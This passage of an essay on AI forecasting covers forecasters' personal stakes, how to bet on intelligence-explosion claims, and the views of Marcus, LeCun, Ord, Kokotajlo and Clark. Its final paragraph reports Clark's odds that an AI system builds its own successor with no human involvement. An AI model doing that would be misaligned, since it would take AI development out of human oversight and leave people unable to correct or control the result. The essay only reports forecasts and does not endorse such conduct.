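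Forecasters also have personal interests. Grunewald disclosed that he worked on AI governance and that a winter would probably cost him his job, though he thought a winter would be better than some alternatives. Employees of AI companies may gain when investors expect rapid progress, while well-known sceptics' reputations depend on AI falling short. These interests show which way a forecast might lean, but not by how much, and they don't make it wrong.

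Betting can give people a reason to be honest, but it works badly for predictions of an intelligence explosion, because someone who expects one may doubt that money will matter afterwards or that anyone will pay. The usual solution is for the sceptic to pay now and the believer to repay a larger sum on an agreed date if no explosion has happened. A winter is easier to bet on if both sides agree on a definition.

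### Where the best-known forecasters stand

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, disputed in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is AGI, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived*. Someone who agrees with him could still expect an intelligence explosion, because automating AI research does not require a system that is good at everything.

Yann LeCun, who helped develop modern neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist for many years, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence (*For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, Alliancy, September 2026). He believes that human-level AI is possible by another route and has founded a company to pursue it, which gives him a commercial stake in being right. His claim has no deadline. It would be clearly wrong if a language model reached human level,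 but much harder to judge if the successful system combined a language model with other methods.

In a 2026 discussion of his essays on AI and computing power, Toby Ord wrote that he expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He does not support the cycle hypothesis, however, since he also takes the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously. If the Epoch Capabilities Index keeps rising by about 14 points a year through 2028, his forecast of a slowdown will be hard to defend.

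Kokotajlo again expects an intelligence explosion in 2027, the date in the title of his scenario, *AI 2027*. "It seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all," he wrote in November, in a comment quoted by Mother Jones. He had publicly moved his forecast later when progress fell behind the scenario. This is somewhat reassuring, since someone who only wanted to defend the scenario would have had little reason to make that change.

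Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who also signed the paper by Chan and colleagues, is nearly as bullish. In May 2026 he put the chance that an AI system would build its own successor with no human involvement at about 30 per cent by 2027 and roughly 60 per cent by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. If 2027 ends without such a system, these figures imply a chance of about 43 per cent that one will appear in 2028.
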